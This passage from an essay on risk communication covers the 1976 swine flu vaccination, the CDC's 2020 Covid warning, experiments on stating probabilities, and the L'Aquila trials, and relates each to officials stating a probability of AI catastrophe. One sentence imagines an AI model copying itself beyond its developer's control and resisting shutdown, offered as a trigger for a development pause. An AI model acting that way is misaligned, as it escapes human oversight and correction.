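In November, doctors in Minnesota reported patients who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, after vaccination. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 1,098 cases nationwide between October and the end of January, including 532 people who had recently been vaccinated. It estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. A later scientific review, summarised in CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines*, found about the same risk. Among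 40 million vaccinated people, that means nearly 400 extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million, which would mean about 20 deaths.

The government suspended the programme on 16 December. It had vaccinated more than 40 million civilians in 11 weeks, twice as many as any earlier flu campaign had reached in a season. That winter, doctors found only a handful of people with swine flu, most of whom had been near pigs. Sencer lost his job in February 1977, soon after a new administration took office.

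Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They also say that a member of the health secretary's staff raised the comparison with 1918, and that the CDC deliberately played it down. That is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, which listed the 1918 pandemic and its 450,000 American deaths as its second fact. But they accept that the decision to start vaccinating on the basis of Fort Dix alone deserves "serious question and debate", and that a president's sponsorship makes a programme harder to change or stop.

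### Whether publishing the range would have helped

As with compulsory testing for AI models, dividing the programme's cost by the loss it would avert gives the probability above which it was worth having. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost the country more than $6 billion if nobody did anything to prevent it. Congress gave the programme $135 million. If vaccination had averted half the loss, the threshold would have been

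$135 million / $3 billion = 4.5%.

This sum is crude because it leaves out side effects and spending by states and private doctors, but the result falls within the range of the experts' private estimates. An adviser who thought a pandemic 2% likely had good reason to oppose the full programme, while one who thought it 20% likely had good reason to support it. Publishing the range would have shown Ford that he was wrong to think the experts agreed.

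The study by Schoenbaum and colleagues used probabilities that some of the advisers had supplied anonymously. Assuming a 10% chance of an epidemic, it found that offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best use of the money. A programme limited to adults aged 25 and over could be justified economically if more than 59% of them accepted. In an August Gallup poll, 53% of Americans had said they intended to have the shot. The study came out on 30 September, the day before vaccination started, too late to influence the plan.

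Even so, the range would probably not have changed Ford's first decision. Mathews thought any chance above zero required a response, and reporters could have quoted either "experts put risk as low as 2%" or Kilbourne. Besides, the main doubters objected to injecting the vaccine into healthy people before anyone had seen a second outbreak, not to making it.

Alexander had asked the committee at what point it would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling, because a shot takes two weeks to work and air travel could carry flu across the country faster than that. Sceptics in the states later claimed they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. The virus never spread, so neither view was tested.

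Numbers would have been more useful to Ford six months later. Suppose his advisers had told him in March that the chance of a pandemic was 10%, and that if one was coming there was a 70% chance of seeing more cases by September. No more had appeared by then. If the lack of cases was certain without a pandemic, the probability should have fallen to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

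That would not have settled the matter, since manufacturers had already made much of the vaccine and finishing the job would cost less than starting it. But it would have given Ford a reason to reconsider the decision. His officials had actually told him that a pandemic was possible, which was as true in September as in March. Neustadt and Fineberg say he was stuck as long as he kept hearing that.

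Neustadt and Fineberg's main advice is to break such a decision into parts and have the experts put a probability on each. If two experts give different numbers, both have to explain why. Otherwise, one who expects a mild pandemic and another who thinks a severe one is barely conceivable can both vote for vaccination without noticing that they disagree. Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted the assumptions made public so that anyone could check them later.

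Neustadt and Fineberg doubted that doctors would agree to give numbers. The scientists who had given figures to the academic study resented it, and many thought that stating numbers in front of laypeople was unprofessional and would mislead the public. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused. Neustadt and Fineberg therefore suggest a second-best method, based on Alexander's question, of asking experts what evidence would make them change course, and what they would do instead. For example, Sencer could have announced that vaccination would begin only after a second outbreak of a certain size.

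An AI minister who doesn't want to give a probability could do the same. She might say that she doesn't support a pause in development today, but would if a model copied itself out of its developer's control and the developer could not shut it down within a day. Voters would still not know how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, but they would know what to expect of her, and she would find it harder to keep calling the risk "serious" while doing nothing new.

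### Messonnier's briefing

On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, who ran the CDC's centre for immunisation and respiratory diseases, told reporters by telephone that the agency expected community spread of the new coronavirus in the United States. She said it was "not so much a question of if this will happen anymore" as of when it would happen and how many people would become severely ill (transcript in CDC 2020).

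Over breakfast, she had told her children that she didn't think they were at risk right then, but that the family needed to prepare for "significant disruption of our lives". She had also asked the local school superintendent about plans for closing schools and teaching online, and she suggested that listeners do the same and think about childcare.

Messonnier's forecast covered only community spread, in which people catch a virus and nobody can tell from whom. She was nearly certain that this would happen, but said she did not know when, or whether the result would be "reasonably mild" or "very severe". A Washington Post reporter had heard that members of Congress were told that morning of a very strong chance of an extremely serious outbreak, and asked whether the CDC agreed. Messonnier did not adopt that wording. She said that officials had for weeks hoped the outbreak would not be severe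 while planning as if it would be. She had kept the likelihood of spread separate from its severity, which Mathews had failed to do in his note to the budget director.

Most of Messonnier's evidence came from abroad. Doctors in the United States had confirmed 14 cases, 12 in travellers and two in people close to another patient. Another 43 people had tested positive after the government brought them home from China's Hubei province or the Diamond Princess cruise ship. None of these cases showed community spread. But Hong Kong, Italy, Iran, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand all had community spread, and the virus had moved fast in the countries where this had recently begun. Messonnier said the previous week's events abroad had raised the agency's expectation of community spread in the United States.

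The low American count was also less reassuring than it looked. The CDC had sent out faulty test kits, only 12 state and local health departments could run the test themselves, and the agency was mainly testing people who had travelled or been close to a known case. It was telling families to prepare for spread that it could hardly detect. An ABC News reporter asked why the agency wasn't testing more widely if spread was only a matter of time. Messonnier replied that it had begun to look for the virus through its flu-tracking system and would expand this over the next couple of weeks.

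A probability would have added much more on severity than on community spread, where "not if but when" already meant something close to 100%. A parent deciding whether to arrange childcare could not tell from anything Messonnier said whether she thought the chance of long school closures was 5% or 50%. More than 50 groups of mathematical modellers were working with the CDC at the time, so the agency might have been able to offer at least a rough range.

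### What followed

The warning conflicted with the Trump administration's assurances that the situation was under control (Winsor, Schumaker and Nathanson, 2020, *CDC warns Americans of 'significant disruption' from coronavirus*). President Trump, who was in India, had said that morning that the virus was a problem that would go away. Larry Kudlow, his chief economic adviser, told the business channel CNBC the same day that the country had contained the virus and that the containment was close to airtight.

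The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 879 points that day (about 3.2%). It had already fallen by more than 1,000 points on the Monday, before Messonnier spoke, as investors reacted to the outbreaks in Italy and South Korea, which were also her main evidence. Many people still blamed her for Tuesday's fall. Some investors may have sold because an official had said what they already suspected, but we can't separate her effect from that of the news using one day's prices, and the same was true of Greenspan in 2007. By 23 March American shares had lost about a third of their value, so anyone who sold because of her avoided a much larger loss.

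According to later press reports, Trump was furious, and on his way home he complained to the health secretary, Alex Azar, and talked of firing Messonnier. At a press conference the next evening he said that he didn't think spread was inevitable and that the number of American cases would soon be close to zero. He also put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response, and Pence's office began to control what health officials said in public.

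Messonnier was still briefing reporters that Friday, and by then doctors had found a patient whose source of infection nobody could identify, according to the CDC (2020) transcript. Her forecast, which seemed to have come true within three days, was in fact late, because tests later showed that a Californian woman with no known travel to an affected country had died of Covid on 6 February. By the end of March nearly every school in the country had closed, and Covid went on to kill more than a million Americans.

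The CDC's regular briefings stopped in March when the White House took over, and Messonnier largely disappeared from public view. CDC officials later told a congressional inquiry that the White House had turned down requests to hold briefings. Messonnier kept her post and worked on vaccination plans. She left in May 2021, under a different president, to join a foundation. The administration silenced her more than it punished her, but that difference may not matter much to an official deciding whether to speak up.

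### Why the outcomes don't settle much

These cases don't settle whether officials should speak plainly or whether they will suffer for it. The 1976 warning blurred the uncertainty and was a false alarm, while Messonnier was frank and right, but a false alarm doesn't show that anyone communicated badly. Suppose the experts in 1976 had agreed on a 10% chance of a pandemic, published it, and been exactly right. There would still have been no pandemic nine times out of ten, and many people would still have called the programme a fiasco. The evidence that officials communicated badly in 1976 is in the memos, and it would be just as strong if swine flu had swept the country.

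A false alarm doesn't show that the decision was wrong either. The 1957 flu pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans, or about one in 2,900. With a 10% chance of another like it, the average person's risk of dying would have been about one in 29,000, roughly 70 times the one in two million risk of dying from the vaccine. So even a vaccine that worked only half the time would have been worth taking for most people, if they could not safely wait. Alexander had asked whether they could.

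Messonnier also had far better evidence than Sencer. Covid was spreading in at least seven places when she spoke, whereas the 1976 swine flu had not been seen outside one army base. She could be blunt because the evidence supported her. If Sencer had bluntly announced that swine flu was coming, he would have been wrong, as Kilbourne was when he warned of it about as plainly as anyone in 1976.

The two officials also asked for very different things. Sencer wanted to vaccinate more than 200 million people, while Messonnier mostly wanted families to think about childcare. A much smaller probability can justify calling a school about childcare than can justify mass vaccination. Messonnier told reporters she hoped people would look back and feel over-prepared. If Covid had faded away like the Fort Dix virus, most families would have lost about an hour.

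President Ford adopted his officials' warning as his own, which led many people to suspect that it was about the coming election, and President Trump contradicted Messonnier's. In both cases, the public could not judge the scientists' view apart from the politics. Sencer lost his job after being wrong, but Messonnier also lost her platform even though she was right, so accuracy seems to have offered little protection. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (Dowdle, 2006) quotes Surgeon General Leroy Burney telling state health officers before the 1957 pandemic that they would face criticism for doing either too much or too little.

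Experiments on how people treat forecasters who turn out to be wrong are a better guide to trust than these two cases. But the cases do offer a way to judge a warning before anybody knows how it will turn out. Messonnier said which event she expected, what she did not know about it, and what had changed her mind. In his memo, Sencer was vague about which event he expected and barely addressed the other two points. Even Messonnier did not say what would make her less worried. By the autumn of 1976, officials badly needed to know what should make them less worried about swine flu.

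### How the CDC rates outbreaks now

The CDC has since made its assessments more systematic. In 2022 it opened a Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, which publishes risk assessments for particular outbreaks. Its analysts rate how likely people are to become infected and how bad the consequences would be, combine the two into an overall risk, and state how confident they are. They also rate the risk separately for different groups. In February 2025, for instance, the agency rated the risk from H5N1 bird flu as low for the general public but moderate to high for people in contact with infected animals.

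A health secretary who read an assessment like this could not easily confuse spread with severity, and would know if the evidence was thin. But the ratings are words, and "low" can be misunderstood as easily as "remote" in an intelligence report. Most of these assessments also describe the current risk. Someone deciding whether to stockpile a bird flu vaccine needs to know the chance that the virus will start spreading easily between people in the next few years, which is closer to what Mathews was asking.

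The CDC has another method for that, the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool. Experts score a flu virus on ten features, such as how well it binds to human cells and how much immunity people already have. The scores produce two results between 1 and 10, one for the virus's potential to cause a pandemic and one for the damage a pandemic would do. These help the agency decide which viruses to make trial vaccines against first. But a score of 6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of a pandemic, and the CDC says the tool does not predict pandemics. A president who asked for the probability of a pandemic today might still get the answer Dickson gave in 1976.

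The CDC is more willing to make forecasts that can soon be checked. In August 2025 it said that Covid, flu and RSV, another common respiratory virus, would together probably cause about as many hospitalizations at the peak of the 2025–26 season as at the previous season's peak. Anyone could compare that forecast with the hospital figures a few months later. Repeated forecasts of this kind build a track record. The CDC had no such record for swine flu in 1976, and no government has one for AI catastrophe.

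A published method also can't guarantee that analysts are free to use it honestly. In August 2025 the White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She later told senators that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, had wanted her to approve vaccine recommendations before seeing the evidence for them. Kennedy denied this. Several senior officials resigned in protest, including Demetre Daskalakis, who held Messonnier's old post. Anyone who now reads that the CDC considers a risk "low", with moderate confidence, has to wonder whether its staff would have been free to call it "high".

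## How listeners judge an official who gives a number

Many of the flu experts of 1976 thought it unprofessional to state a probability in front of laypeople. Experiments since then suggest that laypeople cope with numbers better than those experts feared. They tend to trust a speaker who gives a range more than one who is vague. When an unlikely event happens, they judge a speaker who gave a number less harshly than one who just called the event "unlikely". But most of the experiments were about topics such as unemployment, ball games and lava flows, and few of the speakers were politicians.

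### Uncertainty in figures and in words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text that gave an official figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 in the first group, 4.3 in the second and 3.5 in the third. The vague sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, while the range did not.

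Across all four experiments, with 4,249 participants, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by 0.15. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.) Trust in the source fell by 0.21 with the vague sentence and by 0.03 with the range. In one experiment, which used migration figures, people who disliked immigration and people who favoured it reacted to the range in much the same way. The team also tested a range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about it. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% did not measurably reduce trust in the figure or the statisticians.

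Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, made the same comparison with 10,519 people, using Covid statistics. Giving a range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not change trust in its source.

Participants in a study by van der Bles and colleagues noticed when a number came with a range but paid little attention to the range's width. When the width was doubled, they did not find the number significantly more uncertain. If listeners treat p(doom) the same way, an official who says "5% to 50%" may sound about as sure of herself as one who says "9% to 11%".

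These studies also concerned facts about the present, which statisticians had measured. A minister's probability of AI catastrophe is not based on a survey, and an honest minister will say so. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022), a study of 6,489 people, found that they trusted and used public health information less when they learned that the evidence was weak or of uncertain quality. An official who adds "and I have low confidence in that" will therefore probably find that people rely less on her number. People should rely less on such a number, so this is hardly a reason to leave the caveat out.

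People also differ in how they judge a government that gives a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes American studies by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which officials discussed environmental health risks. Depending on the study, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

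### Advisers who sound unsure

A person can be uncertain about the world while sounding confident in her assessment of it. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested how people react to uncertainty and to a lack of confidence separately, in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who predicted things like the results of ball games after hearing from an adviser. Participants rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for saying that a team had a 57% chance of winning rather than that it would win. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. The exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably".

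In a later set of studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people a numerical estimate with or without a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true answer. In all but one study, people were at least somewhat more inclined to follow the adviser who included the interval, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

An official who calmly says "about 10%" would probably fare better with listeners than one who admits how unsure she is of her p(doom). Hinton called such figures wild guesses, and Irving said he was not claiming precision. Both remarks resemble "I am not sure" more than "57%", and remarks like that made advisers less credible in these studies. But baseball fans know that a good judge of the game can do no better than 57%, while nobody knows what probability a good judge of AI catastrophe would give. An official who sounds as confident as the sports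 adviser therefore claims an expertise she may not have.

### "I think" and "there is"

Small changes in wording affect whether people hear a probability as an opinion or a fact. In 2016 the Norwegian psychologists Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen published five studies comparing statements such as "I am 70% certain" with "It is 70% certain" or "There is a 70% probability". Listeners thought speakers who used the impersonal forms knew more, and would recommend acting on a lower probability if it was stated that way. They thought "I am" revealed more about the speaker's views and made the speaker more accountable.

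Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, objected that some of these studies had changed both the pronoun and the choice between "certain" and "probability" at the same time. To separate the effects, they asked 192 people to rate eight sentences about rain that all gave an 80% chance. On a four-point scale from subjective opinion to objective fact, "I'd say there is an 80% chance" averaged 1.8 and "There is an 80% chance" averaged 3.0. So the pronoun accounted for most of the difference in ratings, at least for this question.

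The result suggests that people do notice a disclaimer. A minister who says "I'd say about 10%" is giving her personal probability, and most listeners would probably understand that if they heard the whole sentence, but often they don't hear it all. The headline about Irving's estimate left out even the word "about". If an institution says "we estimate a 10% chance" and a reporter writes "there is a 10% chance, according to the institute", no meaning is lost.

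In *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, Løhre and Teigen (2023) later looked at how people judge the speaker. In their first study, 259 people read about a company head choosing between two projects and a health minister choosing between two ways to handle an outbreak of drug-resistant bacteria. Each leader said either "it is quite uncertain" or "I am quite uncertain" which option was better, or claimed to be certain. Leaders who said "it is" scored 4.7 out of 7 for competence and those who said "I am" scored 3.8, a difference of 0.89 standard deviations. A larger repeat with 632 people found about half that difference, and a third study with 221 people found no reliable difference. The overall estimate is 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 0.74. Admitting uncertainty instead of claiming certainty also hurt the health minister more than the company head.

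In another of the studies, 187 people compared two managers directly. They thought the manager who said "it is uncertain" was more competent and the one who said "I am uncertain" was more honest. The effect on honesty was about twice as large. An official who wants to seem competent therefore has a reason to present her own doubt as a fact about the world. With AI, that would mislead people, because much of the uncertainty comes from what she and everyone else have not found out.

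These 2023 studies tested only verbal expressions of uncertainty, not numbers, so they don't show whether "I think 10%" would lower listeners' opinion of a minister as much as "I am uncertain". Listeners may also judge scientists less harshly than ministers. Juanchich (2024), summarizing this research, notes that people generally trust "it is uncertain" more than "I am uncertain", except when the speaker is an expert.

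People rated uncertain leaders who decided to gather more information at 5.2 for competence, compared with 4.4 for those who picked an option anyway. An AI minister who gives a very uncertain probability might therefore seem more competent if she also announces research to reduce the uncertainty.

### How people read probability words

People may misunderstand an official who uses words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a fixed scale much like the intelligence agencies'. David Budescu and colleagues tested it by asking more than 10,000 people in 24 countries to read sentences from the panel's reports and give the probability they thought each one conveyed. "Very likely" means more than 90% on the scale, but most people put it at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.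 People also took phrases for low probabilities to mean higher ones than the panel intended.

Some participants saw the numerical range printed next to the word. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that this raised the share of correct readings from 27% to 40%, and doubled it for the most extreme terms. Even so, most of these participants gave an answer outside the range in front of them. One of the researchers thought that people let their opinions influence their reading. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to let its authors give a narrower range where the evidence allowed, such as "likely (65–75%)".

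If people read words as closer to 50% than the speaker intends, replacing a word with a number should make small risks seem smaller and large risks seem larger. Two studies fit this prediction. In one, described by Jenkins, Harris and Lark in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, people were more willing to take a medicine when the probabilities of its side effects, all 14% or less, were given as numbers. In the other, more people recommended evacuating from a volcano when probabilities of around 50% and 80% were given as numbers. If the same holds for AI, a minister who replaces "a small risk" with "1%" would reduce support for precautions, and one who replaces "a serious risk" with "60%" would increase it. National security professionals became more cautious when they saw numbers, but those experiments don't contradict this, since the task was to approve or reject a risky operation.

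Another problem with "unlikely" is that it directs attention to the event not happening, while "a small chance" directs attention to the possibility that it will. When researchers show people a chart of how far past floods reached and ask them to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend ... km", many choose a distance beyond anything on the chart. The word can therefore make people picture something that never happens, even though they translate it into too high a percentage. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, criticise the IPCC for recommending "unlikely" over positive phrases such as "a small probability". An official who thinks AI catastrophe is improbable but worth preparing for has the same reason to avoid the word.

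### When the unlikely thing happens

Jenkins and colleagues studied what people think of a forecaster after an improbable event occurs. In their first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist said that lava was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 kilometres, that there was a "20% likelihood" of this, or both, in either order. The lava then went further. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after.

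The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, but lost most after saying "unlikely" and least after saying "20%". Wording explained about 8% of the variation in that loss and 22% of the variation in how correct people thought the forecast was, although all four groups heard what the experimenters treated as the same forecast. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" did worse than the number alone, and people seem to have focused on whichever expression came first.

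Two further experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used floods and forest fires. The second confirmed that "unlikely" did worst. Forecasts of 20%, 10–30% and 15–25% did not reliably differ in their effect. An earlier study of terrorism forecasts found that forecasters who gave a range kept more credibility than those who gave a single figure, so it is still unclear whether giving a range helps after a surprise.

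The wording changed what people thought of the expert much more than what they would do. It had no effect on whether they would evacuate a city in the first experiment, or on how much they would pay for insurance in the second. The participants were also online volunteers with nothing at stake.

These results apply to AI events smaller than extinction. Suppose a minister says that an AI system is unlikely to cause a national power cut this year, and then one does. She would probably be better off if she had said "about 10%". With extinction, she is more likely to be embarrassed by warning of a catastrophe that doesn't come, and a number may not protect her from that. In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), the same team also tested events that forecasters had called likely but that didn't happen, and found that words and numbers did about equally well.

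*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) examined trust in a government representative who spoke about Covid vaccines. People heard how effective a vaccine was, stated either with its uncertainty or with greater certainty, and then learned that it worked less well than claimed. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among those who had heard about the uncertainty. It is reasonable to expect that an official who says early on what might change her estimate of AI risk would also lose less trust if the estimate later changed.

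### Warnings about AI

Critics of talk about extinction often argue that it distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American, between February and June 2024. Each participant read either no headlines or five on one theme: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

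The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The exception was the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

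So a warning about extinction probably doesn't make the public forget about bias, but it could still distract a government. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Voters can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but time a minister spends on superintelligence is no longer available for deepfakes.

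Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, not a stated probability. Their second experiment measured support for AI policies, but the article's main text doesn't give the result. The Harvard event provides limited evidence on how policy views change with beliefs about risk. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The share who wanted reducing the risk to be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to rise, and the surveys had no comparison group that missed the talks. Much of the change in estimates came from newcomers, 60% of whom raised theirs and none of whom lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them. If this pattern is typical, an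 official's number will have the most influence on people who know the least about the subject.

### Whether the speaker's office matters

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a study in Spain in which a message about a fictional flu outbreak appeared to come from the director of the health ministry. People trusted the ministry less when the message expressed uncertainty, even if it added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of health risks. Another study compared scientists and politicians talking about face masks, and found that hedging with words such as "might" did not reduce trust in them.

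Disagreement among experts seems to damage trust more than doubt does. Gretton and Mastroianni report that conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced trust in scientists, and did so more when researchers disagreed than when one source changed its advice. If this carries over to AI, a minister could move from 10% to 5% without losing much trust, but a minister who says 5% while her chief scientist says 50% could lower trust in both. That favours agreeing on an institutional estimate, provided the agreement is real. Another study in their review found that greater agreement among experts raised support for environmental policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among people who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion.

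### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments had a serving official give a numerical probability of human extinction. Most were about events that people can picture and can check within days or years. People may well treat a 10% chance of extinction very differently from a 10% chance of a flood. They might panic, ignore it, or decide that the speaker is odd.

A researcher could test this fairly cheaply. Participants would watch a short interview in which either an AI minister or a government scientist is asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2050. The speaker would give one of four answers:

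- the risk is serious, with no number;
- "I think it's about 10%";
- the government's AI institute estimates about 10%;
- nobody can estimate it, with reasons.

That makes eight groups. Afterwards, participants would say what probability they think the speaker would give and how far they trust the speaker and the institute. They would also say whether they support compulsory testing of AI models and a long pause in development, with the cost of each stated. Some groups could hear 1% or 40% instead of 10%, to test whether support for these policies depends on the number or only on the mention of extinction.

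To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two answers, a researcher would need about 1,570 people per answer, or 6,280 in all. That is feasible, since Kerr and colleagues recruited more than 10,000. The same sample could show whether giving a number affects trust in a minister differently from trust in a scientist, but only if the two effects differ by about 0.2 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take four times as many people.

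A second stage could test how years without a catastrophe affect an official's reputation. Participants would hear that one minister had put the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 20%, that a rival had put it at 1%, and that five years had since passed without one. Those are the figures Anna and Ben gave, and the five years should raise the rival's chance of being right only from 50% to about 53%. If participants typically put the rival's chance at 80%, officials would have good reason to fear that the public will hold a sound warning against them.

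## L'Aquila and the legal risks of speaking

An official who doesn't mind looking foolish may still fear being taken to court. People with that fear usually cite L'Aquila, a city in central Italy where an earthquake killed more than 300 people in April 2009. Nobody went to jail, and the only conviction that stood was that of an official who had told residents there was no danger. The popular version of the story, that Italy jailed scientists for failing to predict the earthquake, is wrong.

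### The tremors, the meeting and the interview

Small earthquakes had been shaking the area for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was telling people he could predict bigger ones from radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground. In late March he warned of a damaging earthquake at Sulmona, a town about 50 kilometres away. It didn't come, and the authorities reported him for causing alarm. On 30 March a tremor of about magnitude 4.1 frightened people in L'Aquila.

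Guido Bertolaso, who headed Italy's disaster agency, the Civil Protection Department, sent a group of experts to the city. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano quotes a wiretapped call in which he told a regional official that this was a "media operation" because "we want to reassure people".

The experts met for about an hour on 31 March as the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on disasters. Enzo Boschi, head of the national geophysics institute, said that a major earthquake like the one that wrecked the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but that he couldn't rule it out.

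In a television interview shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy and a hydraulics specialist, said the scientific community was telling him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. When the interviewer asked whether people should have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. Viewers took his reassurance to be the experts' conclusion.

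The claim about energy was wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1, so a few hundred small tremors hardly reduce the stored energy. A swarm makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely, although nearly all swarms end without one.

On the night of 5 April two strong shocks hit the city, at about 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. Many local families had always gone outdoors after a strong tremor and slept in their cars, but this time some stayed in bed. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake came at 3.32 a.m.

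### What the courts decided

According to the trial court's written reasons (Tribunale di L'Aquila, *Motivazione*), prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six of the experts with manslaughter and causing injury through joint negligence. In October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, sentenced all seven to six years in prison. He accepted that nobody can predict earthquakes but found that the defendants had analysed the risk superficially. Physics World reports that in his 943 pages of reasons he also condemned their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation.

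Billi also had to find that words had caused the deaths of people killed by collapsing buildings. Italian lawyers use the term "psychic causation" when a speaker influences a decision that leads to someone's death. According to Crispi's *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018), Billi relied on a theory from social psychology about how communities come to share a picture of a danger, while the appeal court relied on generalisations from common experience. Neither method can show how many people would have gone outside if De Bernardinis had said nothing. Relatives testified that his reassurance had kept their families indoors, and they may well have been right, but they were remembering it after a disaster.

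In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six experts. They upheld some of the counts against De Bernardinis and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter* describes residents outside the court shouting "shame". The judges found that the experts had in effect said the chance of a major earthquake was unchanged, which neither raised the alarm nor ruled out such an earthquake. They also found that the 31 March gathering did not meet the legal requirements for a commission meeting. They held De Bernardinis liable because he had wrongly reassured the public on television. Italy's Supreme Court confirmed both results a year later, as Cartlidge reported in *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (2015). A court separately acquitted Bertolaso.

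The press helped spread the popular version. Mackinnon (2014), covering the appeal for the news agency AFP, opened by reporting that seven scientists who had faced jail "for failing to predict" the earthquake had been cleared. Later in the article, Mackinnon reported that the trial court had convicted them of negligently downplaying the risk, and that one of the seven had not been fully cleared.

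The Italian courts therefore punished De Bernardinis for saying, without good grounds, that there was no danger to people whose lives depended on his advice. "No danger" amounts to a probability of zero. If he had said that a destructive earthquake was unlikely that week but more likely than usual, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case. But an equally baseless number, such as "one in a million", would not have protected him, because it would also have persuaded people to go back to bed.

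Much of the damage at L'Aquila came from the experts' silence, which let the public go on thinking that De Bernardinis had spoken for them. A scientist who watched the experts live for two years under a six-year sentence before they won might reasonably decide to say nothing in public, but that would be the wrong lesson. If an AI minister says "my scientists tell me there is no danger", and they have told her nothing of the kind, they should correct her in writing the same day.

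A later civil case shows how hard it is to assign blame for a decision to stay indoors. In 2022 a judge in L'Aquila awarded damages to relatives of people killed in one collapsed building, but found the victims 30% responsible because they had stayed inside after the second shock. The court assigned 40% of the blame to the builder's heirs and 15% to each of two ministries, according to VelvetMag (2022), an Italian magazine. A lawyer whose daughter had died asked how the victims could be at fault when the Supreme Court had upheld a conviction over the advice they received.

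### Publishing earthquake probabilities as a routine

After the disaster, the Italian government asked the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, a group of Italian and foreign experts, what to tell the public in future. The commission's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), distinguishes between predicting, which means stating that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place and period, and forecasting, which means giving a probability. By that definition, De Bernardinis and Giuliani had both made predictions, which nobody has a reliable way of making.

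Forecasts are possible because earthquakes cluster, and seismologists have long records of how often small ones lead to large ones. The commission advised Italy to develop such forecasts and continuously inform the public of them. It also wanted officials to decide in advance what they would do if the probability passed certain thresholds.

The probabilities are awkward to explain. Suppose the chance of a destructive earthquake near a city is 1 in 20,000 in an ordinary week, and a swarm raises it a hundredfold, to 1 in 200, or 0.5%. A newspaper could accurately report this as "a hundred times the normal risk" or as "a 99.5% chance that nothing will happen".

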